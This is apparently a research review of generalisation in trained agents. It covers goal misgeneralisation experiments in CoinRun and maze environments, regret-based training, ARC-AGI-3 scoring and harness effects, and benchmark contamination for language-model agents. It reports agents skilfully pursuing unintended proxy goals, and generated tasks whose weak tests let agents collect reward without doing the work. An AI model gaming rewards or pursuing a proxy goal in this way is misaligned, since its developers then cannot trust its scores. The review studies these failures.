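The largest improvement in agents trained on random levels has come from training them for longer with more simulations in parallel. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained agents with SFL for up to a trillion steps, 200 times the original budget, using three seeds. With the original 2,048 parallel simulations, scores levelled off within 10 billion steps and then declined. With 1,048,576 simulations spread over 128 GPUs, scores kept rising until training ended, and the benefit was greatest on large levels.

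Beukman and colleagues attribute the early plateau to updates that change the policy too much based on too little data. Running more simulations provides more data for each round of learning, which makes the updates less noisy. At 256 steps per simulation, each round uses about 268 million steps, compared with 524,000 in the original set-up. A trillion steps is therefore only about 3,700 rounds, compared with about 9,500 in the 2024 experiments. Letting SFL search through more random levels and store more of the good ones was not enough on its own to prevent the plateau.

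A discrepancy in one setting casts some doubt on the comparison with the original set-up. The setting limits how far PPO, the learning algorithm, can move the policy in each round. Beukman and colleagues say they kept the 2024 values, but they list this limit as 0.2, whereas Matthews and colleagues list 0.02. One figure may be a misprint. If both are correct, the rerun was more prone to an early plateau than the original, since Beukman and colleagues found that looser limits cause early plateaus.

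The main measure is the solve rate on a fixed sample of random levels, which is an in-distribution test. More simulations also led to higher scores on the hand-designed levels, but the curves were much noisier. The slow progress on large levels in 2024 was therefore probably due as much to the training set-up as to the levels. PLR and ACCEL were no better than domain randomisation under that earlier set-up, and nobody has yet shown whether this holds with a million simulations.

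## Levels that reveal which goal an agent learned

An agent can fail a new level because it lacks the skill to solve it, or because it is skilfully doing something its designers did not intend. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent still avoided every obstacle, but it followed the partner and kept losing points, ending with a lower score than an agent would usually get by standing still.

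A low score alone therefore does not show which failure occurred. Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only if the agent behaves badly in the new setting, visibly keeps its skills, and does almost as well as possible at some other non-trivial task. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that its neural network represents a goal.

### CoinRun with a moved coin

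In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin, its only source of reward, while avoiding enemies and other hazards. In the original game, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned to run right therefore does as well as one that has learned to collect coins, no matter how many new levels researchers test them on.

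In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers counted dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, which they measured on levels like those in training. They counted reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralisation, which they measured on levels with moved coins, so the two rates come from different runs.

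Langosco and colleagues published the rates as a graph, but *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports exact figures from a repeat of the experiment. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. It missed the coin in the other 40.87%, and must have died in some of those. A simple program that chose at random between three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50%, because a coin often lies in the path of anything travelling right. Without that baseline, 59% would look like partial success. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may have beaten the program only by avoiding hazards. In one replay, it keeps jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

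Langosco and colleagues used another baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents ran past the visible coin slightly less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have weakly influenced them. Armstrong and colleagues scored their agents differently, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often, and more randomisation reduced the rate further. Small displacements helped less in a related maze experiment, where a mouse had to reach cheese placed somewhere in a region around the upper right corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large.

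### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test, which compares two probabilities for an agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, and the second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over simple policies that respond to what is in front of them without pursuing a goal. By their definition, an agent misgeneralises if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

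In a test on scripted paths in a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to paths that led to the goal's old position, and 7% to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. Paths to the correct goal also scored 99.99%, so the reward is still needed to tell a right goal from a wrong one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition does not fix how low the reward must be. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A simpler check is to score the same test runs twice, once for the intended goal and once for the suspected proxy, an unintended goal that earned similar rewards in training.

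### When separating levels are rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used this check to study training sets in which few levels separate the two goals. On a non-distinguishing (ambiguous) level, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. On a distinguishing (separating) level, at least one such policy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C.

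Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are separating. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average return. If α is 0.001, training for average return can get within 0.001 of the optimum and still produce that agent. But the agent's regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) may be close to 1 on a separating level, so a method that selects high-regret levels should keep selecting separating ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on any mixture of levels from the level space.

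The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. With a partial view, some regret may be unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the generator may then produce only levels where regret cannot fall further.

The experiments used three 13-by-13 grid environments in which a mouse sees the whole maze. The last column of the table gives the share of separating levels at which domain randomisation produced agents with the intended goal.

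| Environment and reward | Ambiguous levels | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner: reach the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish: reach the cheese | Cheese and dish on the same tile | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests: open chests, using one key for each | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

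In Keys and Chests, the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. This does little harm when keys are scarce, but wastes time when there are more keys than chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 levels from the separating generator. They compared domain randomisation with Robust PLR and ACCEL, two methods that replay high-regret levels. They ran both replay methods with two measures of regret. The first subtracted the agent's current average return from its highest return so far on the level, and the second subtracted it from the exact best return, calculated by a path-finding algorithm.

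In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were separating, but domain randomisation did not. The settings imply that a domain-randomisation agent played about 1.6 million mazes, so it learned the wrong goal even though about 16,000 of them had the cheese placed at random. ACCEL with exact regret learned the intended goal in all three environments at every tested share of separating levels above zero. At the lowest share, 0.001%, its random generator would have produced only about 16 separating mazes in a whole Cheese in the Corner run, but ACCEL could multiply these by storing edited copies.

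The agents did well on ambiguous levels, and those that missed the cheese on separating levels often reached the corner or the dish instead, so the low scores were not due to general incompetence. The evidence is weaker for Keys and Chests, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues could report only the average number of keys the mouse carried.

Runs with regret-based methods took about twice as long as runs with domain randomisation, although both used the same number of steps for learning. Extra training doesn't seem to let domain randomisation catch up, at least in Cheese on a Dish. When 0.1% of the levels were separating, it gradually improved after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough for it to match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million.

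The exact thresholds depend on how the researchers built the environments. In Cheese on a Dish, they used six channels of the agent's input to show the dish's position and only one to show the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn. With one channel for each, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even at low shares.

### Where regret-based training still failed

Neither Robust PLR nor the main version of ACCEL learned the intended goal when the random generator produced no levels that reveal which goal an agent learned. Robust PLR had no such levels to replay, and ACCEL's edits moved the walls and the mouse but not the cheese. A version of ACCEL that could also move the cheese did learn the intended goal, because its edits created the missing levels.

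In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts. An agent seldom scores highly by chance on a level with only three chests, so the estimate was too low and ACCEL did not favour the separating levels. ACCEL's ability to copy levels seems to have made this worse, since it did even worse than Robust PLR with the same estimate.

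Several agents also failed only when the cheese was in particular places, which an average over random levels could easily hide. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this by taking the agent from one run of each training set-up in Cheese in the Corner and testing it on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Agents trained with more advanced methods or more separating levels generally handled more positions.

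### Choosing levels that test the goal

A level tests which goal an agent has learned only if the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour on it. Making the level harder doesn't help by itself. Suppose an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and learned to go to that corner rather than to the cheese. Any number of long, winding mazes with the cheese in that corner would reveal less about its goal than one open 5-by-5 grid with the cheese somewhere else.

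In the table below, the mouse starts in the centre of that open grid. The corner-seeking agent takes a random shortest route to the top right corner and stops there.

| Test level | Cheese-seeking agent | Corner-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hard mazes, cheese in the top right corner | 100% | 100% |
| Open grid, cheese in the bottom left corner | 100% | 0% |
| Open grid, cheese one tile up and one tile right of the mouse | 100% | 67% |
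| Open grid, cheese on a random tile | 100% | 17% |

Both agents get a perfect score on the eight hard mazes, although one of them has the wrong goal. The open grid with the cheese in the bottom left corner is far easier, but the corner-seeking agent fails it while the other agent solves it. Averaged over all nine levels, the corner-seeking agent would still score 89%, so levels that reveal which goal an agent learned need a separate score.

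The other two rows show why moving the cheese may not be enough. Four of the six shortest routes to the corner pass through the tile diagonally next to the mouse, so an agent heading for the corner often collects cheese there by accident. Each route also covers four of the 24 possible cheese positions, so the agent succeeds 17% of the time even when the position is random. A test with randomly moved objects therefore needs a baseline like the ones in CoinRun. The usual maze suite cannot show which of two objects an agent would choose, because its levels contain a single goal.

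In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) built levels to test which goal an agent had learned. They trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour, then put them in small mazes with two objects. They covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, ran each agent 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither in 200 steps. Counting "neither" separately keeps failures to navigate from looking like preferences. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

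Their agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a maze experiment. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A designer cannot safely guess which feature an agent will follow, so a test has to vary both.

### Proxies that nobody thought of

A designer must already have a particular proxy in mind to build a level that separates it from the intended goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun separates "get the coin" from "run right", but an agent whose goal is to reach the end wall would also run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues considered this possibility and made the end wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, which supports "run right" over "reach the wall".

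*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the problem. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but different ones elsewhere, an agent that behaves optimally in training may still pursue the wrong goal. Likewise, adding test levels where both goals have the same optimal policies does not help to tell them apart.

Inspecting the agent can sometimes suggest a proxy to test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree that people can read. The agent trained in a grid where the goal and the lava never moved, and its rules solved that layout without capturing the general task. The researchers then built test levels with the goal and lava in other places. A policy that is a large neural network is much harder to read this way.

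Regret-based training doesn't need a list of proxies, because it selects levels by how much of the intended reward the agent misses, whatever the cause. But the reward has to be correct on those levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get it wrong in rare cases. The method also cannot use a separating level that its generator and edits never produce.

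## Hidden human-made games and benchmarks for language-model agents

The maze, race-track and robot agents in the earlier sections trained on levels from generators with published descriptions, so anyone can check whether a test level lay outside their training. For example, a generator limited to 25 blocks could not have produced the Labyrinth maze, which needs about 72. Outsiders cannot make this check for a commercial language model, because its developer does not disclose what it trained on. Test designers therefore keep the test levels secret. The most prominent hidden test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 human-made video games that the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) released in March 2026.

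### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize explains how it made the games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move at a time by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so a person or model has to discover both by experimenting. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

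The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also wanted every game to be new, so they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also ran programs that moved at random for up to a million steps to help find levels that a player could beat by luck.

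ARC Prize then paid members of the public to play. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this test, so it means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. A game that only one person in ten could finish would still have a 26% chance of being kept.

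People's advantage may also come partly from how easily they recognise shapes and movement in the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games in text, and in these versions people no longer had the advantage in number of steps that they have in the originals. However, the text versions only approximate the games' logic.

### How the number of moves affects the score

An agent earns more for completing a level in fewer moves. If it takes a moves and the human baseline is h, its score on that level is

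min(1.15, (h/a)²).

The baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed the level, so those who gave up do not count. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the agent can reason for as long as it likes between them. (ARC Prize's printed formula squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.)

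Each level's weight equals its position in the game, so later levels count more. An agent's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games have 183 levels, or about seven each. In a game with seven levels, the first is worth 1/28 of the score and the last is worth 1/4.

The overall score is the average over all games, and quite different performances can produce the same score. An agent scores 25% if it completes every level with twice as many moves as the baseline, or if it matches the baseline in a quarter of the games and completes no levels in the rest.

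To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent that takes more than five times the human median on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because such a slow solution would score less than 4% for the level. But agents have to complete the levels in order, so a stopped agent also scores nothing on every later level. An agent that needs six times the human median on level 3 of a seven-level game, and matches the median on the rest, would score about 90% without the limit but 11% with it.

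### The rise from 0.50% to 62.7%

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and divided the other 110 into two hidden sets of 55. It uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and the "fully private" set for a competition. It says the hidden games are harder than the public ones and have largely different rules. The official scores below come from the semi-private set.

The best model at release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. With seven levels per game, an agent could earn that score by matching the baseline on the first level of about eight games and completing no other levels. ARC Prize published this figure in April, after changing the scoring rule. In March, The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that Opus 4.6 had 0.25% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. The earlier rule compared agents with the second-best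 human player and gave no credit for beating that player. The new rule is generally more lenient, yet GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else probably changed too. All these scores are too close to zero for the ranking to be very informative.

The scores then rose quickly. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Alberto, lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A model could get that score by finishing every game with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in 63% of the games and failing the others completely.

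### One model, two harnesses

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same hidden games. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations (compaction).

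The table shows the results for each reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness ($1,000s) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
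| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at its lowest effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, as TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on effort but does not always rise with it, since "low" did worse than "none".

The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when its only memory is its own notes. Every company's model faces the same restriction, so this is the figure to compare with the 30.2% for Opus 5. The 99.9% measures Astra together with OpenAI's memory management. That setup is arguably closer to the human test, since people remember what they were thinking a move earlier. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. Scores under those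 conditions are too high for the games to distinguish Astra from a better player.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this harness understated Sol's performance. With preserved reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares with Opus 5's 30.2%. But 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title. The discrepancy may arise because OpenAI measured the tripling on the public games, which are easier. If so, its 38.3% is not comparable with either official score.

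François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for these games. A custom harness can raise scores a lot without making the model better at new games in general. Researchers at Duke University, working with ARC Prize, developed such a harness using three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that such harnesses fail on unseen games. But neither game is among the three ARC Prize names, so the results may instead show that a harness can help with one new game and not another.

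ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them separately on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. An EconoTimes news report from 28 October 2026 repeats the September figures.

### The limits of secrecy

If the hidden games have not leaked, a model cannot have memorised their solutions. ARC Prize showed why this matters by releasing a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games. For the same reason, it keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. But most outside researchers cannot access the hidden games. *Schema* and *VISTA* (2026), for instance, report results on the 25 public games, so their scores are not comparable with the official ones.

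Keeping games hidden doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. ARC Prize describes how this could work for its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of grid puzzles. A model generates millions of new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the correct solutions. ARC Prize believes that leading models did train on large amounts of such data, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles.

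The same doubt applies to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. ARC Prize credits its score to better reasoning. In Guanghan Ning's tests on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on a particular genre of game, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. Better reasoning and targeted training could both have contributed.

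ARC Prize says its hidden games are out-of-distribution relative to its public ones. Outsiders cannot verify this because they cannot see the hidden games. They also cannot compare either set with a model's training data.

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the developer's servers, so it calls that set of games semi-private and acknowledges a small risk of leaks. It guards its fully private set more closely, but using that set to test a commercial model would carry the same risk.

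### Repeated tests on the same hidden games

A hidden test can lose value even if nobody sees the games, because developers learn something about them from each published score. A developer who tests several versions of a model and reports only the best score overstates the model's ability, as in the Kinetix example with ten saved agents. The effect is smaller with 55 games than with ten levels, but the best of ten versions that each have a true score of 50% would still score about 60% on average. A developer who keeps adjusting a model in response to its scores is using the hidden games for tuning.

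Astra's 99.9% is the highest of six scores with the adapter, but the other five are between 96.7% and 98.6%, so picking the best made little difference. The temptation to pick the best score is stronger in ARC Prize's public competition on Kaggle, where entrants submit programs to play the hidden games. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one successful entrant found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly. That fits the claim that the public and hidden games differ, but it also gives entrants a reason to rely on leaderboard scores instead. Using separate games for the final ranking, as the *Sonic* contest did with its levels, would remove that reason.

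### Training language models on generated tasks

Some researchers avoid part of the secrecy problem by doing the last stage of training themselves. They train a language model with public weights by reinforcement learning on generated tasks, then compare it with the original on tasks that people wrote. This is the closest equivalent to training on random mazes and testing on hand-designed ones.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 13,565 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. A language model wrote the instructions, the files and the tests that check the result. A second model judged that 76.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and that 10.9% gave away the answer. The second model then tried to repair the faulty tasks, because an agent can earn rewards on them without learning to do them.

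*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer but longer tasks. For each of its 1,170 environments, a program builds a complete, correct version of the data, such as a shop's sales records, then damages a copy for the agent to repair. Because the correct state is known at every stage, the agent can earn partial rewards for progress.

Wang, Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 environments for *Agent World Model* (2026) and trained agents on 526 of them. Each environment is a small simulated service, such as an online shop, with a database and a set of tools.

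The table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks each model completed on a single attempt. Where the researchers did several runs, the figure is the average across them.

| Study | Original model | Human-made benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.6% | 43.9% |
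| Hu and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.4% | 79.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 27B | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 tasks | 4% | 10% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 27B | Agents' Last Exam, computing and maths | 12% | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B | τ²-bench (customer service) | 26.4% | 33.5% |

The generated tasks clearly helped the smaller terminal model, whose gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was equal to about eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The 16-point gain on a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Lite, is less trustworthy because Ivison and colleagues used scores on that benchmark to choose which saved version of each model to report. Their 27-billion-parameter model did not improve measurably on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

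Hu and colleagues report that their trained model matches GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam when each has five attempts per task. Judging from the published percentages, the set has only 18 tasks, and each model solved five. The original Qwen model solved three, so the gain is two tasks. With a single attempt per task, Astra is ahead, solving 28% to the trained model's 16%.

### Checking for overlap

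These researchers have their own training tasks, so they can compare those tasks with the test. Ivison and colleagues found no run of 13 consecutive words or word fragments that appeared in both. Hu and colleagues also found none, even with runs of eight. Such checks catch copied text but miss reworded tasks.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much vocabulary the tasks share, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). A typical task in Agents' Last Exam scores 0.22 against the most similar training task and 0.28 against the most similar other task in the exam. The training tasks therefore resemble the exam almost as closely as its own tasks resemble one another. This is because Hu and colleagues designed their environments to target the exam, much as the programmers of the arcade-game generators had studied the test levels. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 or 4.0 scores 0.13 against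 the most similar training task and about 0.25 against the most similar other task in its own benchmark, so those benchmarks are a better test of transfer.

Uneven scores can also suggest that training tasks overlap with a benchmark. Training the same Qwen model on EnvScaler, a rival set of environments, raised its τ²-bench score to 39.4%, higher than Wang and colleagues achieved, but lowered its score on a general tool-use benchmark from 53.8% to 36.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench. The scores don't prove this, because training that specialises in customer service could have the same effect.

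None of these comparisons covers the original model's training. Qwen's developers publish its weights but not its training data, which may include public benchmark tasks. That would inflate scores both before and after reinforcement learning, so the gain is more reliable than the final score. The gain is still not fully reliable, because reinforcement learning might improve a model's use of solutions from its original training data. The models that write the training tasks may also have been trained on the benchmarks, and could reproduce a test task in new words. Researchers could rule out both problems by testing on tasks that people wrote after all the models involved had finished training.
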